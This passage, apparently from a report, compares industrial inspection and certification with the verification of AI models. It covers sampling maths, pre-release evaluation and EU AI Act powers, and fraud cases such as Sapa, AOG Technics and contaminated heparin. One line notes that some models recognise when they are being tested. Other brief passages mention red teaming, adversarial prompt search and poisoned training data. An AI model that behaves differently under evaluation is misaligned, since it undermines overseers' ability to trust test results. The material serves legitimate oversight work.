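Arrival inspection can be expensive too. The handout from Purdue University ranks inspection methods by cost and risk, from testing every delivered item to accepting deliveries with no inspection ("dock to stock"). Most receivers test a sample, and the chance that a sample will reveal a problem is easy to calculate.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the bolts in a large delivery are bad. A bolt drawn at random then has a 99 per cent chance of being good. For 100 draws to produce only good bolts, this has to happen 100 times in a row, and the chance of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. So the inspector has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one bad bolt. For any share of bad items p and any number of draws n, the formula is:

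chance of finding at least one bad item = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To raise the chance of drawing at least one bad item to 95 per cent when 1 per cent are bad, the inspector needs about 298 draws. For a 95 per cent chance, the number of draws needed is roughly three divided by the share of bad items, which gives 3,000 for one bad item in a thousand and 30,000 for one in ten thousand. The size of the delivery hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. The same formula gives the 4 per cent chance mentioned earlier for a sample of 1,000 of Anthropic's transcripts.

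An inspector can also use the formula in reverse. If all 298 bolts in a sample pass, she can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the delivery is bad. In a delivery of 100,000 bolts, that could mean up to about 1,000 bad ones, which may be acceptable for garden furniture but not for aircraft.

Whether to inspect at all also depends on money. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who influenced quality control in post-war Japan, gave a break-even rule. Let k₁ be the cost of inspecting one item, k₂ the cost of letting a bad one through, and p the fraction of items that are bad. Skipping inspection costs an average of p × k₂ per item, so the buyer should inspect everything if p is greater than k₁/k₂, and nothing if p is smaller.

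If inspecting an item costs $50 and missing a defect costs $10,000, the break-even defect rate is 50/10,000, or 0.5 per cent. Inspecting every item in a delivery of 1,000 costs $50,000. Skipping inspection leads to ten failures costing $100,000 if 1 per cent of the items are defective, but only two failures costing $20,000 if 0.2 per cent are. A buyer who knows the defect rate and trusts it to stay the same has no reason to take samples, because the cheapest choice is to inspect either every item or none. Few buyers know the rate that well, so they take samples partly to estimate it and to notice when it changes.

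The calculation also assumes that the inspection catches every defect. If it catches only half, each inspection saves half as much on average, so the break-even defect rate in the example doubles to 1 per cent.

A dishonest maker can defeat both formulas. In the sampling formula, p is the chance that a draw will look bad to the inspector. A maker who knows she always takes bolts from the top of the crate can put the bad ones at the bottom. She can prevent this by drawing at random from the whole crate. Random draws don't help if the maker has chosen a defect that her test can't detect, as with the contaminated blood thinner heparin that passed the routine tests of its day. She could then test every item and still find nothing, so instead of a larger sample she needs a different test, preferably one the maker didn't expect.

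### Testing an AI model before release

For AI models, the closest equivalent of arrival inspection is pre-release testing, in which outside evaluators, either private organisations or state bodies, examine a finished or nearly finished model before the public can use it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written by Britain's AI Security Institute before it took that name in February 2025, describes the main types of test.

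The cheapest evaluation is an automated test, in which the model answers a large set of questions or tasks and another model, calibrated by human experts, grades it. In an agent test, the evaluators connect the model to software tools and give it a longer job, often to find a "flag", a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model. In a human uplift study, people attempt a task with the model's help, and the evaluators compare their results with those of people who had only existing tools such as a search engine.

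The institute arranged these tests in tiers. The automated ones took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A worrying result led to one or two weeks of more manual work, and the most thorough tests could take several weeks. Warehouse inspection works similarly when one bad bolt in a sample leads to a closer look at the delivery. Both methods have the same weakness, since a dangerous ability that the quick tests miss never triggers the slower ones. The institute called the reliability of the lower tiers an open question.

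In 2026 many evaluators get less time than this. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 got about a week. More recently, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with GPT-6 Astra and received four, after it had already narrowed its assessment, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

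Charnock and colleagues judge that evaluators with less than about three weeks usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, and often find only obvious weaknesses. But the developer may keep changing the model during a 20-day evaluation, and the public may then get a version that nobody outside the company has tested. Only a buyer who receives the weights could detect the change by comparing hashes.

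The depth of access also varies. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access may add the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, some of its internal signals, and permission to train it further on the evaluators' own examples. White-box access lets them examine and change the internal calculations freely. Outsiders rarely get more than black-box access, which is a pity because a model is unusually easy to inspect in depth. Cutting a weld open destroys it, but an evaluator can retrain a copy of a model's weights to reveal what was hidden, then delete the copy without harming the original.

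Most evaluators examine the model on the developer's computers, through the developer's interface and for as long as the developer allows. The developer may also be able to read every question. These terms undermine the best argument for arrival inspection, which is that the receiver chooses the test and owns the instruments. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". A health service that can refuse to buy has somewhat more bargaining power than a nonprofit that depends on an invitation.

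Even so, pre-release tests are good at proving that a model can do something. If a model breaks into a test system or gives correct instructions for a dangerous experiment, the result proves the ability, however the model learned it. The tests can also be used to compare a new model with earlier ones on the same tasks, and to show that a known trick gets past its safeguards.

Proving that a model can't do something is much harder, because the evaluators may have asked badly. The Security Institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to bring out abilities close to what a determined user could achieve, and that the science was too young for its results to certify that a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to make test results meaningful outside the test setting. Some models also recognise when somebody is testing them. But without these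 imperfect tests, there is often only the developer's word to rely on, and Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce considers evaluation results among the industry's best evidence about safety.

### When the draws are prompts

The sampling formula was made for a delivery of many similar parts, but a model is a single object. An evaluator who sends 298 prompts draws 298 situations in which to observe the same model, and p is the share of such situations in which it answers badly. Most models also generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Each draw is therefore a prompt together with one of the answers the model might give to it.

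Suppose the health service picks 3,000 questions at random from those its nurses ask, and doctors find no dangerous answers among the model's replies. The service can then be 95 per cent confident that the model answers fewer than about one in a thousand such questions dangerously. If the nurses ask a million questions a month, that result is still consistent with up to about 1,000 dangerous answers a month.

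Suppose a senior nurse can check an answer for $2 and a missed dangerous answer costs $10,000 on average. Under Deming's rule, the break-even rate is 0.02 per cent, or one dangerous answer in 5,000. By the shortcut above, the health service would need about 15,000 answers with no dangerous ones before it could stop checking with the same confidence. The test found nothing wrong, but it is too small to justify dropping the senior nurse.

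All of this holds only for the kind of question that the health service sampled. If it opens the model to patients, who describe their symptoms differently and may be frightened, it has to draw a new sample. The draws must also be independent, so an evaluator who tests a thousand rewordings of one question about insulin learns a lot about the model's answers on insulin but can't count them as a thousand draws.

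The formula is of little use against an attacker, who searches for a prompt that works instead of picking prompts at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible twenty-token prompts. No evaluator can try more than a tiny fraction of them, and a model that fails on one in a trillion will almost certainly pass a random test. Charnock and colleagues write that sampling alone can't cover the space of inputs efficiently, so the result depends on the evaluator's technique for drawing out bad behaviour. A skilled tester with fifty well-chosen prompts may find more bad behaviour than a program with a million random ones, though she can't turn her results into a failure rate.

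Deeper access to a model can replace some of the sampling. Suppose a model responds to a certain prompt with a forbidden sentence once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator with black-box access would need about 30,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can read the token probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact sentence almost at once by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This works only for wordings the evaluator has thought of, but it can find rare behaviour that sampling would probably miss.

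The health service can also run a test that no other evaluator could. It can give the model the first half of a real patient record and see whether the model supplies the rest. If the model correctly completes details that it couldn't have guessed or found elsewhere, the developer has very probably broken its promise. If it doesn't, that is much weaker evidence that the developer kept its promise, since models don't memorise all their training data. The service would also want to run this test on its own machines to avoid sending patient records to the developer.

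### What the European Commission may demand

The European Union addresses the problem of bargaining power through law. *Article 92* of its AI Act allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models (those with a wide range of uses, such as the models behind chatbots), to evaluate such a model itself. The Office can do this to check whether the developer has complied with the Act, if the information it has already requested under Article 91 isn't enough. It can also do so to investigate "systemic risks" at Union level, in particular after its panel of independent scientists has raised an alert.

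Before asking for access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. A formal request must state the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusal. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Office needs one of the two grounds each time, so these powers don't amount to routine inspection before every release.

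Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives much more detail. The Commission may ask for the weights, for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and for everything that the developer's own employees can reach. It can also set a minimum connection speed, so that a developer can't formally comply while making the tests too slow to finish.

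The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The receiver can then run tests that the maker can't watch, as a buyer of bolts routinely can. The developer may object to an expert who lacks independence, and when appointing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they had with a developer over at least the previous twelve months.

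In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market temporarily before opening formal proceedings, if it has preliminary evidence of a breach and sees a risk of serious damage. Voluntary evaluators have no comparable power. The regulation entered into force only on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), so there has been little time to see how the Commission will use this power.

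When a model is hosted in a rented data centre, the developer must give access, even though someone else owns the machines. The developer would presumably need a clause in its cloud contract that lets the Commission's experts in. The list of possible access focuses on the current model. It doesn't mention training data, earlier checkpoints or the training facility, though its wording is open-ended and employee-level access might include some of them. The AI Office would probably start with the developer's documents to learn whether patient records went into a model.

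## The case for relying on records, and what happened when they were false

A document is often the quickest way to learn how someone made a product, and for some facts it is the only way left. A mechanic who picks up a used turbine blade can see scratches and wear, but she needs its papers to learn how many flights it has made and which repair shop last worked on it. Aircraft parts come with "a lifetime of paperwork", the airline consultant Robert Mann told Fortune (2023).

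Records also suit a buyer with thousands of suppliers, who can't keep an inspector in every plant but can demand a certificate with every delivery. One test can serve many customers. A mill that sells a batch of aluminium to ten firms can break one sample and send all ten the result, whereas ten arrival inspections would mean breaking ten more samples. Jim Norman, NASA's director for launch services, explained that the agency does some testing of its own but can't retest every component, so it pays suppliers to test and certify some of them.

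A signature also makes somebody liable. If a part breaks, its maker may say it was an honest mistake, but a signed certificate with an invented test result is much harder to explain, and prosecutors can build a fraud case on it. This liability probably deters many people from inventing results, but only if they think somebody may one day check the certificate against other evidence.

### Who signs

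Under the long-standing wording of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, an official may accept goods on the supplier's certificate of conformance, also called a certificate of compliance, instead of inspecting them at source. This is allowed if a defect would cause only small losses, or if the supplier's reputation makes it likely that the goods are sound and that the supplier would replace bad ones without a dispute. The government keeps its right to inspect the goods in either case. The reputation test is weak because a supplier can keep a good reputation for years by issuing false certificates.

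A bare certificate of conformance contains no measurements. European steel buyers can ask for more under EN 10204, a standard that defines four types of document a mill may send with its metal.

| Type | What the buyer gets | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | A statement that the metal meets the order, without test results | The manufacturer |
| 2.2 | The same statement, with results from metal made by the same process | The manufacturer |
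| 3.1 | Results from the delivered metal or the batch it came from | The manufacturer's inspection representative, who must be independent of the production department |
| 3.2 | The same results as in 3.1 | That representative, plus an inspector whom the buyer appoints or official rules designate |

A type 2.2 report can be accurate and still describe steel that went to another buyer. Type 3.1 fixes this, but everyone who vouches for the results works for the mill. Only type 3.2 involves an outside inspector, and its value depends on what the inspector does. An inspector who watches the tensile test is carrying out a source inspection, and the certificate records it. One who only compares the mill's figures with the order can't tell whether those figures are true.

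### Audit reports on a cloud company

Cloud companies use a similar arrangement because they can't let every customer send an auditor. The company hires an accounting firm, known as a service auditor, to examine its controls, then shows the report to its customers. The auditor has a conflict of interest because the company pays it, but the reports have other limits even when the auditor is scrupulous.

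The most familiar kind is SOC 2, which follows criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. ISAE 3402 is an international standard for reports on controls that affect customers' financial accounts. If the cloud company bills by the chip-hour, its ISAE 3402 report may cover the accuracy of the meters, which would help an auditor check a promise about total computation.

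Under both standards, a Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Suppose the health-service training run lasted from July to September, and the cloud company's latest Type 2 report covers the twelve months to 30 June. The auditor may have picked 25 of that year's new door badges and confirmed that a manager had approved each one. This is decent evidence that the company controls who enters the building, but the auditor tested nothing from July to September. The company can cover the gap with a letter stating that nothing important has changed, but there is only the company's word for this until the next report comes out.

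A report may also leave out subcontractors. If the cloud company rents its building and the landlord employs the guards, the company can exclude the guards from its report, and the reader then needs the landlord's report too. The auditor also assumes that customers carry out their own duties, such as closing the accounts of engineers who leave. When the building's owner, the cloud operator and the tenant are three separate firms, somebody has to check that the reports fit together and that their dates cover the run.

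Even a complete set would not show whether the promise about patient records was kept, because the service auditor examined how the cloud company runs its facility and did not check which files the tenant trained on.

### Papers for an AI model

The European Union's AI Act requires documents that come much closer to answering the health service's questions. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Annex XI requires it to include where the training data came from, how the developer selected it, and how much computation the training used. This covers both questions, but the health service has no right to see the documentation. A firm that builds the model into its own system gets a shorter set of information under Annex XII, which covers the origin of the data but not the total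 computation.

The developer writes these documents itself and needs no outside signature, so they resemble the lower grades of steel certificate. But the Commission can fine a developer that answers a formal request with incorrect or misleading information.

Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, make a similar complaint about model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models. Developers write these cards by hand, and readers cannot confirm that they are complete or accurate.

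Software engineers have tried to prevent false records by having someone other than the developer sign them. SLSA, a framework for securing the software supply chain, grades the record of how a program was built. At the first level, the record has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service must produce and sign it. At the third, the service must also keep the signing key out of reach of the developer's own build steps. EN 10204 addresses the same concern, that the person who benefits from a good result shouldn't be the only one to vouch for it.

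Model signing is simpler. The publisher hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. The signature is not evidence of how the publisher trained the model.

An AI bill of materials is a list of what went into a model, such as the datasets, the software and any earlier model the developer started from. It extends the software bill of materials, which does the same for ordinary programs. The two main formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI. Few developers use AI bills of materials so far. Vandendriessche and colleagues cite a survey in which only about half of the respondents were familiar with even the software version.

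### AIBoMGen, step by step

AIBoMGen, which Vandendriessche and colleagues built at Ghent University, writes and signs a bill of materials automatically during training. The developer submits a starting model, a dataset and the settings through a web interface, and the platform trains the model. The developer can't run any code on the training machines, which is essential because someone who could run arbitrary code there could also falsify the record.

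One of the platform's machines downloads the files into a container, an isolated software environment, and trains the model. It records the software versions and the settings, such as the batch size and the number of passes through the data. After training, it computes a hash of each input and output file, including the dataset, the starting model, the finished model, the performance figures and the logs.

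The machine writes these hashes into an attestation file and signs it. The file follows in-toto, a scheme for recording each step of a software supply chain. The machine then generates the bill of materials, with a reference to the attestation file, and signs that too. The platform manages the single key used for all the signatures, so the developer can't sign a more favorable version later.

The platform offers a verifier four checks:

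- She can upload the bill of materials, and the platform validates its format, its signature and the attestation file behind it.
- She can submit the attestation file alone if she has nothing else.
- She can submit it together with a file she has received, such as the finished model, to find out whether the hashes match.
- She can ask the platform to compare all the files in its own storage with the recorded hashes.

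The record takes very little time to make. On one computer with a consumer graphics card, making it took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds per job on average, whether the training took 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. That is about 3 per cent of the shortest job and less than 0.2 per cent of the longest.

These models were tiny, but hashing probably wouldn't be the obstacle for large ones. The final weights of a large model may fill a terabyte, which a processor core could hash in about 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second. Hashing the training data and checkpoints too would still take little computation compared with a ninety-day training run on 10,000 chips.

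The ban on the developer's own code is much harder to carry over to the largest models, whose developers write their own training software and often change it during a run. AIBoMGen accepts only approved workflows in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, for sorting items into classes or predicting numbers from tables and images. Vandendriessche and colleagues call AIBoMGen a proof of concept that is not meant for production, and suggest that trusted hardware might later allow a wider range of code.

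Suppose the health service's developer had nevertheless used a much larger version of AIBoMGen. The auditor could demand the dataset, confirm that its hash matched the signed one, and search it for patient records. But the developer could have trained a model on patient records elsewhere and submitted it as the starting model. The platform would hash that model correctly, and the bill of materials would be accurate but wouldn't show that patient records had been used. Vandendriessche and colleagues want to link bills of materials into a chain that covers a model's whole history, which would close this gap only if every earlier step had an accurate bill of materials.

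The platform has a related weakness with poisoned data, which somebody has altered to make the model misbehave. It checks a dataset's structure but not whether the contents are malicious, so poisoned data with the right structure passes. Anyone who stole the signing key or broke out of the container could also produce false records.

A bill of materials can therefore be unchanged since the platform signed it and still have been false at the time. The buyer's confidence that it was true depends on how the signer got the information. AIBoMGen's platform ran the training itself, so it had a good basis for stating which files were used. If the developer signs its own log, an auditor needs another way to test it, such as repeating or proving parts of the computation, or attestation from the chips.

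### Sapa's aluminium

For 19 years, Sapa Profiles in Portland, Oregon, put false numbers on its own certificates. The company made aluminium extrusions, which are lengths of metal shaped by pushing them through an opening with a press. Its laboratory ran tensile tests, in which a machine slowly pulls a sample until it breaks. These tests measure the stress at which the metal deforms permanently, the greatest stress it can take, and how far it stretches.

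In its *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2019) with the U.S. Department of Justice, Sapa's parent company admitted that a plant manager and his colleagues changed failing test results by hand from 1996 or earlier until about 2006. On the results form returned by the laboratory, the manager would turn a 1 into a 7, or white out a number and write in a better one, and somebody would mark the result "OK". An assistant then typed the new numbers onto the certificate. The manager was colour-blind and sometimes used a different colour of ink from the laboratory's. Anyone who saw the form might have noticed the changes, but customers received only the typed certificate.

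More than 2,000 results went out this way to over 200 customers. From about 2002 until September 2015, Dennis Balius, who supervised the main testing laboratory, led a second scheme in which employees altered at least 4,000 results in the company's computer system. By 2006 Sapa's software could produce certificates directly from the stored results, so no one had to type them, but people could still edit the results.

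Balius also told employees to run the testing machines too fast or cut the samples incorrectly, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results*. Even an accurate copy of the machine's reading would then have misled the customer, and only someone in the laboratory could have seen why. The employees wanted to avoid scrapping metal, and their bonuses depended partly on how much the plant produced.

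Some of the aluminium went into frangible joints, which explosives break to separate parts of a rocket. NASA lost two satellites, the Orbiting Carbon Observatory in 2009 and Glory in 2011, when the shell around each one failed to open after launch. The first investigations found no root cause. NASA later concluded that Sapa's metal caused both losses, which came to more than $700 million. Sapa disputes that conclusion, and the settlement did not decide the question.

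NASA's technical investigation led its inspector general and the Justice Department to get involved, so investigators seem to have started from the failed launches rather than from an audit of the laboratory. Inside the company, there had also been a complaint about the misconduct, and Sapa later parted with an employee who had failed to properly investigate and report it. The falsification went on for more than six years after the first satellite was lost.

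NASA spent about $9 million assessing how the metal affected its operations, and the Justice Department put the cost of replacing the affected joints in the Missile Defense Agency's missiles at about $15.3 million. The two companies agreed to pay $46 million. According to the Justice Department, the subsidiary pleaded guilty to mail fraud and received three years' probation. Balius went to prison for three years. The companies also audited all their tensile laboratories in the United States and automated the tests.

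A customer could have cut a piece off an extrusion and had an independent laboratory test it to breaking point. If any of Sapa's hundreds of customers did so, it didn't end the scheme. They were buying certified metal partly to avoid the expense of testing it themselves.

### AOG Technics and the forged engine papers

Sapa certified metal that it had made, whereas AOG Technics, a British trader in aircraft parts, forged other companies' documents. According to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*, AOG sold over 60,000 engine parts with forged Authorised Release Certificates between January 2019 and July 2023. An approved organisation uses these certificates to vouch that a part is fit to fly. The parts brought in £6.9 million, or about £115 each. Most were for the CFM56, the most widely used commercial aircraft engine.

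AOG's director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, altered genuine certificates on his home computer. Berberi (2026) reports in *The Great Airplane Engine Scam* that a maintenance worker at TAP Air Portugal had sent him 140 of them as PDFs. AOG's website listed warehouses in Britain, Frankfurt, Miami and Singapore, and its quality managers had LinkedIn profiles with stock photographs. AOG's only real employees were Zamora, his wife at the time, her relative and the nanny.

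The fraud was discovered in 2023 because of a damper, a small part that reduces vibration. TAP's mechanics were fitting it when they saw that it was worn, although its papers described it as new. On 21 June TAP raised the matter with Safran, the French company that makes the CFM56 jointly with General Electric. Within a few hours, Safran established that the employee named in the signature did not exist.

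TAP found 24 suspicious forms from AOG within 20 days, according to Hepher, Insinna and Shepardson of Reuters. No one had raised an alarm for four years about a 2019 form signed by a "Geoffrey Chirac". CFM, the joint venture that sells the engine, discovered that it had bought some of the parts itself. CFM had counted 68 affected engines when Fortune (2023) reported on its lawsuit against AOG in early September, and 126 soon afterwards. Berberi now puts the number at about 200, less than 1 per cent of the 21,000 in service.

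EASA, the European aviation regulator, asked airlines and repair shops in its alert *Aircraft Parts Distributed by AOG Technics* to search their records for parts that had come from AOG, directly or through others. It asked them to contact the organisation named on each part's certificate, quarantine the part if that organisation said the certificate was not its own, and replace any such part already in an engine. American Airlines alone spent £23 million on 28 engines. The Serious Fraud Office estimates the total loss at over £39.3 million, nearly six times what AOG had charged for the parts.

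Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025, and on 23 February 2026 the court sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison. A separate case over the proceeds of the crime was still open that day, according to an update to the Serious Fraud Office's *AOG Technics Ltd* (2024).

Digital signatures would have made this fraud much harder, because Zamora didn't have Safran's secret key. They would not have prevented the fraud at Sapa, whose own staff would have signed the false numbers. Even with signatures, a trader might send out the same genuine certificate with twenty different washers if the washers have no serial numbers. Such reuse is easier to catch with AI models, since a hash ties a certificate to one exact file.

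A phone call to Safran would have exposed any of the false certificates. Addison Schonland, an analyst at AirInsight, told Berberi that buyers had skipped basic checks on a new and unknown supplier to save money. That seems fair, although CFM's own purchases suggest the mistake was easy to make. Britain required no official approval to set up as a distributor. Transonic Aviation, a private certification firm in the United States, had listed AOG as a client with a certification number, which would have reassured any buyer who looked AOG up there.

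### The files at Creusot Forge

The forge at Le Creusot in Burgundy makes very large steel parts for nuclear reactors, and the French nuclear company Areva bought it in 2006. In late 2014, tests on a reactor vessel head similar to the one at the new Flamanville plant found a zone with about 0.30 per cent carbon instead of the intended 0.22 per cent. Too much carbon makes this steel less tough. ASN, France's nuclear safety authority at the time, announced the finding in April 2015 and had Areva review the forge's past work. When the first review covered only a few years, ASN told Areva to look further back.

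In spring 2016, Areva reported that it had found irregularities in the manufacturing files of about 400 parts, going back to 1965. About 50 of the parts were in operating French reactors. ASN described inconsistencies, altered entries and omissions in the manufacturing settings and test results. Some of this may have been carelessness, and an irregular file doesn't prove that the part is weak. But staff had marked some of the files with two bars, which suggests that people at the forge knew which ones had problems.

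One of the parts was the lower shell of a steam generator at the Fessenheim 2 reactor. The forge had made it in 2008 by a method that didn't match the technical file ASN had received. ASN suspended the steam generator's certificate in July 2016, and the reactor stayed shut until spring 2018 while Areva and the operator, EDF, assembled new evidence that the steel was strong enough. EDF also had to review the files for the Creusot parts in all its reactors, and ASN scheduled that review to run until the end of 2018.

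Customers and authorities give nuclear forgings far more attention than spare washers, yet inspectors visited Le Creusot many times over those five decades without uncovering the practice. It was finally exposed by evidence that had been in the forge's own archive all along.

### What exposed the false records

Physical evidence came first at AOG and Le Creusot, and probably at Sapa. The TAP mechanics noticed the wear only because they happened to be fitting the part, so theirs was something like a late arrival inspection. At Le Creusot, a laboratory test of a similar component prompted the regulator to ask for the files. Sapa's customers got their evidence from failed launches, if NASA is right about the cause. No tip from an insider is known to have started any of the three investigations, although someone tried to give one in the Sapa case.

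Source inspection exposed none of them either, but this is weaker evidence against it than it may seem, because frauds that inspectors catch early are less likely to be written about. If an inspector catches a plant manager altering records with correction fluid in his first week, the company dismisses him and the fraud doesn't last nineteen years. Anyone who went to see AOG's warehouse in Frankfurt would also have caught that fraud easily. At Sapa, an inspector could have found the alterations by comparing the laboratory's forms with the certificates, but would have missed them by only touring the presses.

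People who defend records similarly argue that a list of famous frauds can't show how often certificates are false, because nobody reports on the millions that are accurate. Michele Dickstein, the president of the Aviation Suppliers Association, told Reuters that it is "extremely difficult" for unapproved parts to enter the supply chain. Her association works for the suppliers, but AOG's parts reached only a small share of CFM56 engines, which is consistent with her view. Sapa's 6,000 altered results amount to a little over 300 a year, but the share of results that were altered can't be calculated without the total number of tests.

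The missing base rate is not very reassuring, because the count of known frauds is only a minimum. Anyone counting them in 2005 would have missed both Sapa and Le Creusot, which were then well under way. How far the count falls short depends on how hard people look for fraud.

A buyer could estimate the rate of false certificates by checking a sample of those it receives, as it would sample goods. It would ask each named issuer whether the document is genuine and, where possible, retest the product. Phone calls would catch forgeries like AOG's at little cost. Catching falsified test results like Sapa's would take a laboratory, and the buyer would then have to trust that laboratory's records.

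The best argument for relying on records may be that they let airlines find AOG's parts after TAP's discovery. Repair shops had written down what they bought, from whom, and which engine it went into. CFM went to court to obtain AOG's sales documents for the same purpose. Without these records, the airlines would have had to search all 21,000 engines. At the roughly £820,000 that American Airlines spent per engine, that would have cost about £17 billion, so they would probably have left many of the parts in place.

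AI developers may need to trace faults in the same way. Researchers at Stanford University found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image models. A developer with an accurate bill of materials for every model could look up which ones had used the dataset and which later models were built from them. Without those records, it would have to rely on its engineers' memories.

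## What the finished product and its papers no longer show

Supporters of source inspection and of arrival inspection disagree about how much of a product's history anyone can recover after delivery. Inspectors at the plant are mostly an expense if a good laboratory can recover nearly all of it, but if much of it is lost, the buyer needs someone there during the work, or at least a trustworthy record made at the time. The investigations of a contaminated drug and of Boeing's door plug give some idea of what tends to survive.

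### Heparin that passed its tests

Heparin is a blood thinner extracted from pig intestines and used during heart surgery and dialysis. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the supply chain. Small workshops in Chinese villages made crude heparin, and consolidators mixed batches from many workshops. Plants such as Changzhou SPL then purified the mixture for Baxter, which supplied about half of the American market.

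In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to receive reports of severe allergic reactions in dialysis patients. The patients had been given heparin that met the official standard. Devlin, Mycroft-West and colleagues explain in *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* (2019) that the standard relied mainly on a clotting test, which compared a sample's strength as a blood thinner with that of a control. Such a test detects diluted heparin by its lower strength, so it works only if the added substance does not itself slow clotting.

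Somebody had added oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), a chemically altered form of a cheap dietary supplement, to the heparin. The Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *Staff Testimony* (2008), written for a House of Representatives hearing, quotes an FDA official who put the cost of OSCS at about $20 a kilogram, compared with $2,000 for crude heparin.

Scientists identified OSCS mainly with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which uses a strong magnetic field and radio waves to produce a pattern of peaks that depends on a sample's chemical structure. Contaminated samples have an extra peak close to one of heparin's own, as the spectra in *A New Approach for Heparin Standardization* show. The scientists also used capillary electrophoresis, in which an electric field pulls molecules through a very thin tube and separates OSCS from heparin because OSCS carries more charge. By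 late February the FDA could tell good batches from bad ones, and on 17 March it named the contaminant.

When Baxter's supplier went back and tested its heparin in 2008, it found that the contamination had begun in 2006, so a better test on arrival could have caught it more than a year before the crisis. The FDA introduced such tests for imports in March 2008, and by June 2010 it had found the contaminant, OSCS, in three of 141 samples. These findings support arrival inspection, although Devlin and colleagues warn that methods aimed at OSCS may not protect patients from a different contaminant.

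But the FDA could not tell from the chemistry who had added the OSCS, and it never found out. One consolidator refused to let FDA inspectors walk through the laboratory or see its records. China's drug regulator had sealed some firms' stocks, which kept at least one firm from working out which of its suppliers were responsible. Mendes, Meneghetti and colleagues later found several oversulfated contaminants in crude heparin (*Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants*, 2019). This suggests that someone added them before purification, but chemistry alone can't trace a consolidator's mixture to one workshop.

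The hospital records had gaps too. The FDA examined 94 reports of deaths among patients who had received heparin, but only 13 gave the batch number. It judged that heparin had probably caused three of the deaths but could not tell whether those patients had received contaminated heparin. These gaps are probably one reason death counts range from at least 81 in the staff testimony to more than 100 in Devlin and colleagues' article.

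The FDA had not inspected Changzhou SPL before approving it as Baxter's supplier in 2004. Instead of "Changzhou SPL Pharmaceutical", an FDA employee had picked "Changzhou Pharmaceutical" from a menu, so the agency saw no need for a visit because its inspectors had been to that plant in 2002. The agency admitted the mix-up in February 2008, according to *Wrong drug plant inspected in China* (Associated Press, 2008). The FDA inspected no Chinese heparin firms in the 20 months before the crisis.

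It is less clear that a visit would have prevented the deaths. The subcommittee's staff concede that an inspection in 2004 could not have detected the counterfeit ingredient that was in the crude heparin supply three years later. Baxter audited the plant in September 2007, and its auditors were satisfied that the problems they raised had been resolved. Five months later, FDA inspectors found that the plant could not show that its process removed impurities and had no adequate system for checking its suppliers of crude heparin. A competent inspector could therefore have found the weakness that let OSCS through, but would have needed the right test to detect the OSCS itself.

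### The record nobody wrote

The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the final report of the US accident investigators, describes faint outlines of washers still visible around some of the bolt holes, so somebody had once installed the hardware. The holes had none of the damage that bolts would have caused if the plug had torn loose from them. Parallel lines of dirt and petroleum jelly showed that the plug had crept upward over earlier flights. The missing bolts therefore caused the accident and were not a result of it.

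Nobody could tell from the metal who had opened the plug. Boeing's rules required a removal record whenever someone disturbed a part that had already passed inspection. This record would have listed the steps for putting the plug back and required an inspector to sign at the end. Nobody wrote one, so no inspector checked the plug after the mechanics closed it.

Other records narrowed down who might have opened the plug but did not identify the person. On 17 September 2023, a senior manager noted in Boeing's tracking system that any removal needed a record first. An entry at seven the next morning reads, "door is being opened by mechanic." According to badge data, the door team's manager and four of its members were at the fuselage that morning. None of them said they knew who had opened the plug, and the only team member with experience of the job was on leave. Without a name, the NTSB could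 not establish whether the person had been properly trained.

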